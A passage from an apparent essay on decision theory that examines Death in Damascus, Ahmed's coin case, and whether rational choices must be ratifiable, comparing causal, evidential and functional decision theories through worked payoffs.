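| Go to Aleppo | -50 | about -100 |
| Pay for the coin | -51 | -51 |

Causal decision theory never recommends the coin, whatever the man believes about Death. The causal utilities of the two cities always add up to -100, so at least one city is worth -50 or more, while the coin is always worth -51. Ahmed regards paying for the coin as the only rational choice and concludes that causal decision theory is false.

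The same calculation shows that the coin is unratifiable. A man who supposes that he has paid for it would still expect to do better by keeping the fee and going straight to one of the cities. The two cities are unratifiable for the usual reason. If these are his only options, Harper's rule gives no guidance, even though the coin gives him an even chance of survival and either city gives him almost none.

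If the man can randomise in his own head, Harper can reply that there is no reason to pay the merchant. The half-and-half act then costs nothing, and if Death cannot foresee its result, it is worth -50 and is ratifiable. Lu gives this answer on behalf of causal decision theory, adding that the man could equally toss his own penny. But the answer works only if Death can predict the man's internal mixing no better than the merchant's coin. If Death can foresee the result of the internal mixing, Plommer's calculation applies. Supposing that he mixes internally, the man is sure to die, so mixing is worth -100 and each city is worth -50. The internal mixture, the merchant's coin and the two cities are then all unratifiable. Ahmed's case matters because it separates internal from external devices, which Harper's assumption treats alike.

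The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz works through the possible combinations in a blog post that shares Ahmed's title, *Dicing with death*. He compares a causal theorist who remains undecided between the cities, until something breaks the tie, with an evidential theorist. Converted to the payoffs used here, their average results are:

| What Death can foresee | Causal theorist | Evidential theorist |
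|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | -50 | -51 |
| The coin only | -50 | -100 |
| The tie-break only | -100 | -51 |
| Both | -100 | -100 |

Schwarz counts the first two rows against evidential decision theory. They count against it only if the evidential theorist cannot choose to mix internally, because she would also value that choice at -50. The third row is Ahmed's case, and Schwarz thinks causal theory does not really recommend indecision there. No choice or state of indecision is stable in this case. A man who remains undecided is certain to die, so he has a reason to settle on either city. Once he leans towards one city, the other looks better. If he settles on the coin, he would rather save the fee.

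Schwarz finds this awkward but defensible. He asks the reader to imagine that using the coin means losing both arms. Someone fairly sure that he will use it should also think he has a fair chance of surviving if he goes straight to Aleppo with his arms intact. Using the coin may therefore seem rational only because people assume that some option must be. Still, Schwarz allows that a further rule might rank unstable choices, and notes that deciding to use the coin ranks highest if one evaluates each decision on the assumption that one has made it.

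Weirich's 1986 rule already does something similar. Whether the man chooses a city or the coin, he then has a reason to switch, but the switches form a circle, so no option opposes another. At the second stage the coin is worth -51 and each city about -100, so the rule selects the coin. A theory that uses causal comparisons can therefore agree with Ahmed if it also gives weight to how the man should expect to fare after choosing.

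Lu defends causal decision theory without such a rule. In an undergraduate dissertation written in 2018 and archived in 2025, he first questions whether Ahmed's Death is possible. He asks how Death could know how the man's indecision will end if the man himself cannot tell, and objects to two possible explanations. Death might extrapolate from the man's past behaviour, but the man has never faced this choice before. Or Death might simulate the man's reasoning, but the simulation would stop at the same even balance between the cities. The second objection is weak, because a process in the man's brain must break the tie, and a sufficiently detailed copy of his brain would reproduce that process even if he cannot predict it.

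Lu then compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the shot but leaves a small scar. In the first case, the goalkeeper watches the kicker's muscles and face until the last moment, so using the gadget makes a goal more likely. In the second, the goalkeeper predicts the direction when the kicker walks onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks using the gadget is pointless in this case because the goalkeeper has already decided. He suggests that people who favour Ahmed's coin are imagining the first case, when Death is like the second goalkeeper.

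The comparison won't persuade anyone who agrees with Ahmed. If the second goalkeeper cannot foresee what the gadget will do, kickers who use it will score about half the time, and those who don't, about once in a hundred attempts. Lu concedes that causal theorists will do badly in Ahmed's case if it is a genuine decision problem and they cannot mix for free. He blames the situation, as causal theorists do when people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem end up poorer.

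*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2020) uses Ahmed's case as evidence for a different theory. In its version, the man values his life at $1,000 and the coin costs $1. The coin has a causal utility of $499, while one city is always worth at least $500. The paper also rules out Harper's solution by stipulating that Death can foresee any coin the man tosses in his head. Soares and Levinstein doubt that even committed causal theorists would refuse the merchant's coin.

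Under their alternative, functional decision theory, a person considers what would happen if his decision procedure produced a different result. Death's prediction depends on that procedure, perhaps because Death runs a copy of it. If the procedure had selected Aleppo, Death would have listed Aleppo, even though the man's choice does not cause the entry. With the fee of 1 used above, choosing either city is therefore worth -100 and using the coin -51, so the man should pay for the coin.

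These are also the evidential values, but the two theories give different recommendations when a correlation does not arise through the person's decision procedure. Soares and Levinstein describe a woman who may have termites in her house. An honest blackmailer who knows whether she does, and can predict her response, sends her a letter demanding $1,000. He sends it only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't. Paying would be evidence that she has no termites, so evidential theory recommends it. Functional theory does not, because whether the house has termites does not depend on her decision procedure.

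Soares and Levinstein acknowledge a large gap in the proposal. It requires a person to suppose that a fixed procedure, given fixed inputs, produces a result that it does not produce. They have no general account of what would follow from such an impossible supposition, or of how similar two procedures must be for one to count as a copy of the other. They also allow that some other version of causal theory might recommend Ahmed's coin. For a more general counterexample, they give the man a third option, climbing Mount Olympus, which is worth $500 if Death meets him there and -$1 otherwise. Wherever Death is, both cities are better for him than the mountain, but if Death foresees his destination perfectly, only the mountain brings him anything. This example needs no randomising, but to agree with it the reader must accept an act that is worse than each alternative in every state. Accepting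 Ahmed's coin does not require this, since the coin is better than either city whenever Death is waiting in that city.

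## Must a rational choice be ratifiable?

Suppose the man can toss a coin without penalty, and Death cannot foresee how it will land. Harper's rule then requires him to toss it, even though staying, going and every mixture of the two are worth -50 once he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city.

Gibbard, who published the Damascus problem with Harper, raised this difficulty in 1992. He called the ratifiable act in such cases only "weakly self-ratifying", because a person who adopts it has no reason to prefer it to the alternatives. As Harper reports in *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice*, Gibbard found it strange to require a person to choose one particular mixture when all their options offer equal prospects. Gibbard argued that an equilibrium in a zero-sum game requires only that each player assign the right probabilities to what the other will do. Either player may then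 choose any act that is best by those probabilities, including a pure act.

Harper defends the requirement by arguing that if the man commits to staying, he gains evidence that going would be better, and that this is evidence that the commitment is irrational. Committing to the coin gives him no such evidence. Harper adds that his rule is no more defective for needing mixed acts than game theory's equilibrium requirement is for needing mixed strategies. This comparison doesn't answer Gibbard, who doubts that an equilibrium determines what the players must do.

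The weak step in Harper's argument is the inference from "another act would be better" to "this commitment is irrational". People often decide sensibly and then learn that things will go badly. Death in Damascus is unusual because the man knows beforehand what he will learn from his decision.

### Regret that a person can foresee

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) rules out any decision that you can already tell you will come to regret. He supports this maxim by imagining a friend who shares your values and initial beliefs but has since learned more. The friend may tell you what to do, but not what he has learned. Arntzenius thinks you should take the friend's advice, and that your better-informed future self is in the same position as the friend.

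Evidential decision theory violates the maxim in a small version of Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1. The other holds $10 if a predictor with 90% accuracy predicted that Mary would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The evidential utility is 9 for taking the second box alone and 2 for taking both. Mary types in her choice, then sees the contents before anyone carries out her instruction. If she asks for the second box alone, she will wish she had asked for both, whatever she sees, and she knows this as she types.

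Under causal decision theory, Mary has no such regret, but Johnny does. He has the same psychopath-killing button as Paul in Plommer's discussion and thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath. Pushing would raise this to 90%, and not pushing would lower it to zero. At first, pushing is worth 0.01 × (-100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9. It is worth -89 once he has decided to push and 10 once he has decided not to, so he will regret either decision.

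Arntzenius proposes, borrowing largely from Skyrms, that Johnny gradually adjust his credences (degrees of belief) until he reaches a deliberation fixed point. To show that such a point exists, Arntzenius treats the adjustment as a function from one set of credences to another. He assumes that there are finitely many acts and situations, and that small changes in the initial credences produce only small changes in the resulting ones. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the function leaves at least one set of credences unchanged. The second assumption excludes a predictor who pays only people whose final credences fall strictly between 0 and 1. Arntzenius thinks the laws of physics probably exclude such a predictor too.

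In Johnny's case, pushing and not pushing must both be worth 0 at the fixed point. If r is his probability of being a psychopath and q his probability of pushing, then:

-100r + 10(1 - r) = 0, so r = 1/11

r = 0.9q, so q = 10/99

Arntzenius prints 10/110 for pushing and 9/110 for being a psychopath. With those figures, pushing is worth 1, so Johnny would still have a reason to lean towards it. The error does not affect the general argument.

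Harper lets a chance device make the decision, but Arntzenius does not. He thinks people hardly ever have a suitable device, and that having one would create a different decision problem, with a separate act for every setting of the device. On his view, a mixed decision consists of the credences a person has about her own acts when she finishes deliberating. Decision theory then evaluates those credences rather than the acts. He calls this "odd, to say the least", and admits he is not entirely convinced by it.

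The oddity matters in Damascus because the man should end the evening with equal credence in each city, but the theory does not determine whether he should ride to Aleppo. If he does, then once he notices where he is going, he will be almost sure that Death is there and will regret his choice, which he could also have foreseen. He avoids this regret if he uses Harper's coin, because how it lands is no evidence about where Death is. If the maxim applies to what people do as well as to what they believe, it supports Harper's solution over Arntzenius's own.

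But Arntzenius also states the maxim as an equation, which gives no reason to prefer tossing a coin to simply picking a city. The equation requires an act's present value to equal the value one now expects it to have later. Suppose the man thinks he is equally likely to decide on either city. Staying will be worth -99 if he decides to stay and -1 if he decides to go, so he expects its later value to be -50, which is also its present value. A man who simply picks a city therefore satisfies the equation, although he is certain to regret his choice.

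### Why Joyce rejects the requirement

James Joyce builds on this kind of averaging in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012), which Harper discusses at length. Joyce's main example adapts Egan's Murder Lesion. You are aiming a gun at a despot and care only about whether your fellow citizens will be better off. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that strengthens people's resolve but makes their hands shake. 80% of people with the lesion can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss, while 10% of those without it shoot, and they always hit.

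| | You have the lesion | You don't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | -30 | 10 |
| Don't shoot | 0 | 0 |

Initially, shooting is worth 0.2 × (-30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But finding that you favour shooting is evidence that you have the lesion. Joyce's principle of full information permits you to act on your utilities only if they reflect all the freely available evidence about what your acts would cause. Shooting on the basis of the first calculation would ignore some of that evidence, like asking for another card in blackjack without looking at the one you already hold.

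You therefore recalculate until doing so no longer changes your beliefs. This happens when the probability of the lesion is 0.25, since shooting is then worth 0.25 × (-30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0. Your probability of shooting is then 9/28, or about 0.32. Joyce concludes that you may shoot, refrain or let chance decide. Many people feel that shooting must be irrational, but Joyce gives this feeling little weight because psychologists have found many systematic errors in how people judge acts. Harper suspects that moral qualms about killing also influence the feeling, even though readers are told to set them aside.

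Neither pure act is ratifiable. Two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so shooting is worth about -16.7 to someone who has decided on it. Only one in 19 of those who refrain has the lesion, so shooting is worth about 7.9 to someone who has decided against it. Joyce replies that the present value of shooting already includes both figures:

9/28 × (-16.7) + 19/28 × 7.9 ≈ 0

The expected regret is part of that sum, so giving the mixture extra credit for being ratifiable would count the same consideration twice.

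If you can still lower the gun after deciding to shoot, Joyce's principle requires you to treat your decision as new, freely available evidence and deliberate again. If the decision is final, that evidence comes too late to use. On this account, regret can give you reason to reconsider a revocable choice, but it does not show that an irrevocable one was irrational.

Joyce also argues that you should not fully trust the beliefs behind your future regret, because deciding to shoot will make you think you probably have the lesion even though you know the decision cannot give it to you. This argument is much weaker. By Joyce's own figures, a shooter who puts her chance of having the lesion at two-thirds is exactly right, and she is better informed than she was before deciding.

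### Picking a city

The same reasoning leads the man in Damascus to an even division between the cities, where every option is worth -50 and Joyce would let him pick. The value of staying is again an average:

U(stay) = ½ × (-99) + ½ × (-1) = -50

Harper could object to the second term, which is the value of staying if the man has decided to go. In that case he will not stay, so the figure of -50 depends on the value of an act when he will not perform it. Under Harper's test, each act is evaluated only on the supposition that the man chooses it.

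Joyce can answer that the entry in Death's book is already fixed and the man does not yet know what he will decide, so both cases deserve weight. Harper would have trouble rejecting this answer, because the second half of his own rule ranks acts by their unconditional utilities, which are averages of the same kind. Joyce and Harper disagree about whether the chance that a person will decide otherwise can count in favour of an act.

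Joyce's distrust of later beliefs does not help in Death in Damascus, because a man who has decided to stay and expects Death there is right 99 times in 100. Harper makes a similar point in a note to his 2022 chapter, where he says that the argument about the lesion does not justify ignoring what the man can already infer about the outcome of choosing Aleppo, Damascus or a coin toss.

Joyce (2018) later applied his view to Ahmed's coin, with a perfect predictor. The man is certain that he will die in whichever city he chooses and that he would survive in the other. But he cannot tell which is which until he chooses, so on the evidence he has before choosing, each city offers an even chance of survival. Paying for a coin would only buy him the even chance he already has.

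A betting argument challenges that estimate. Suppose that when the man chooses a city, he can also buy a ticket for 4 that pays 10 if he survives. If he gives himself an even chance, the ticket is worth 5 to him. Buying it raises the value of going to either city from -50 to -49, so he should buy it. But if Death's predictions are right 99 times in 100, then 99 of every 100 men who choose a city and buy the ticket this way will die, and the average buyer will lose 3.9. The seller can make this offer without having seen the appointment book, because she only needs to know how reliable Death is, which the man knows too. Men who buy the ticket and choose a city by tossing a coin that Death can't foresee gain 1 on average.

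If the seller waits until the man has irrevocably chosen a city, the man will put his chance of survival at 1 in 100 and refuse the ticket. The argument therefore works only if he must choose the city and the ticket together.

A causal theorist might add that people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem also end up poorer, and that this does not make them irrational. But someone who has settled on both boxes expects the opaque box to be empty and would refuse an even bet that it is full, so her beliefs match the record of people who choose as she does. A man who picks a city while thinking Death is equally likely to be in either underestimates how often people who choose as he does meet Death. This difference gives Harper a reason to distrust the tie, though it doesn't prove that a coin toss has a higher causal utility.

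Joyce accepts that paying for a coin toss is right in one variant, where the man decides in advance whether to face the usual problem later or pay a fee and let a coin send him to a city. The predictor has already predicted whether he will take the offer and, if it predicted that he will, has rolled a die to decide where to send assassins. If the predictor is 99% reliable and the fee is 1, facing the problem later is worth -99 and taking the offer is worth -51. His later choice of city is now an effect of refusing the offer, so the causal calculation includes how that choice usually ends. By the same calculation, he should pay any fee below 49 to avoid a choice that he will value at -50 when he comes to make it. The two valuations are consistent, since he makes them at different times and is comparing different options, but they make it harder to believe that picking a city is as good as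 tossing a coin.

### When several acts are ratifiable

Even if a rational choice must be ratifiable, more than one option may be ratifiable. In Skyrms's Nice Demon case, the demon pays 1 for the first act and 2 for the second if it predicted that act, and nothing otherwise. Both pure acts are ratifiable. Under the matching assumption, so is a mixture that gives the first act a probability of 2/3, because each act is then worth 2/3. Under Harper's rule, a person chooses among the three by their expected value given her present beliefs. If she is 90% sure that the demon predicted the first act, that act is worth 0.9, the mixture about 0.67 and the second act 0.2, so she must choose the first act, even though it has the smaller prize.

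Weirich objects that these beliefs will be out of date once she decides. But he assumes that thinking takes no time, and he concedes that the first act may be a plausible choice for people who need time to think.

The objection has force even without that assumption. If the demon is almost always right, she can be 90% sure that it predicted the first act only if she is about 90% sure that she will take it. Under Harper's rule, her inclination towards the smaller prize can therefore justify choosing it. The man in Sobel's cinema is also nearly sure that he will stay in his seat, but his confidence rests on good evidence that the popcorn has sold out, so he is right to rely on it. Harper's rule treats the two people alike because it uses their probabilities regardless of where they came from.

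Arntzenius also requires an ideally rational person to be at the fixed point with the highest utility. This gives the right answer in the demon case, where she will be certain of taking the second act and expect a reward of 2. But it gives the wrong answer in the cinema case. A man who is certain he is going for popcorn will also believe there is some, and that fixed point has higher utility than the one where he stays in his seat.

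### Later views

After reviewing Joyce's arguments in 2022, Harper wrote that they had persuaded him to consider backing away from ratifiability as a constraint on rational choice. He kept some reservations. For example, he would still be unwilling to pick either city against a perfectly reliable predictor.

Harper also took a calculation by Sona Ghosh as grounds for exploring further the requirement that a rational choice be ratifiable. Ghosh wrote Joyce's averages for the Murder Lesion as three equations and used a computer to find the probability of each decision. The result was a probability of 1 for the ratifiable mixture, even though all three options had the same utility.

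The corresponding equations for Damascus show why the result carries no weight. Let a, b and c be the man's probabilities of deciding to stay, to toss the coin and to go:

-99a - 50b - c = -50

-50a - 50b - 50c = -50

-a - 50b - 99c = -50

The second equation is the average of the first and third, so it adds no information. Any value of b from 0 to 1 is a solution, as long as a and c are equal and the three probabilities add up to 1. Ghosh's equations are dependent in the same way, so they don't determine a unique answer either. According to a note to the chapter, changing one coefficient in its thirteenth decimal place produced a solution in which the mixture had a probability of 0.

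Harper has a better reply to a case that led Egan to give up on ratifiability. In this example, due to Anil Gupta, cigar smokers would be better off smoking cigarettes, cigarette smokers would be better off smoking cigars, and both would be worst off not smoking. Those who don't smoke are best off as they are, so not smoking is the only ratifiable pure act. Egan thought it absurd for someone inclined to smoke to choose not to on those grounds. Harper answers that a suitable mixed strategy over cigars and cigarettes is also ratifiable and clearly preferable, much as in the shell game.

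Gibbard, replying in the same volume, praises Harper's work on ratifiability but says he is baffled by decision instability. He remains puzzled about cases where the ratifiable act only ties with the others.

Armendt drops the requirement altogether. On his account, causal decision theory endorses, at every stage of deliberation, whichever act is best by a person's current beliefs, so she need not reach a fixed point before acting. Arntzenius's and Joyce's accounts suit people who can deliberate without using time or effort, but when deliberation takes either, it can be rational to stop early and act. Armendt thinks Egan's informants condemn shooting because they stop after one step of deliberation, when another step would make shooting look better again.

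Armendt advises someone who sees where such deliberation is heading to "just pick". Tossing a coin breaks the tie equally well, so on this view Harper's solution is permissible but not required. Foreseeable regret doesn't count against a pure act either, because every pure act in these problems would bring it.

An example from Schwarz shows why it can be a mistake to stop deliberating too soon. A person must open one of two boxes after a predictor has filled them. She thinks the white box is equally likely to contain a million dollars or one dollar, so opening it has an expected payoff of $500,000.50, far more than the black box could contain. But choosing the white box would tell her that it almost certainly contains one dollar and the black box a thousand. Schwarz thinks a rational person should take this into account, and he finds the same pattern in many supposed counterexamples to causal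 decision theory, including Richter's and Egan's. On Armendt's account, someone who had to stop deliberating while she still thought the two amounts equally likely would be right to open the white box, though she would almost certainly find one dollar.

Taking the information into account need not lead to Harper's rule, since Schwarz himself was willing to accept that Ahmed's case has no stable choice.
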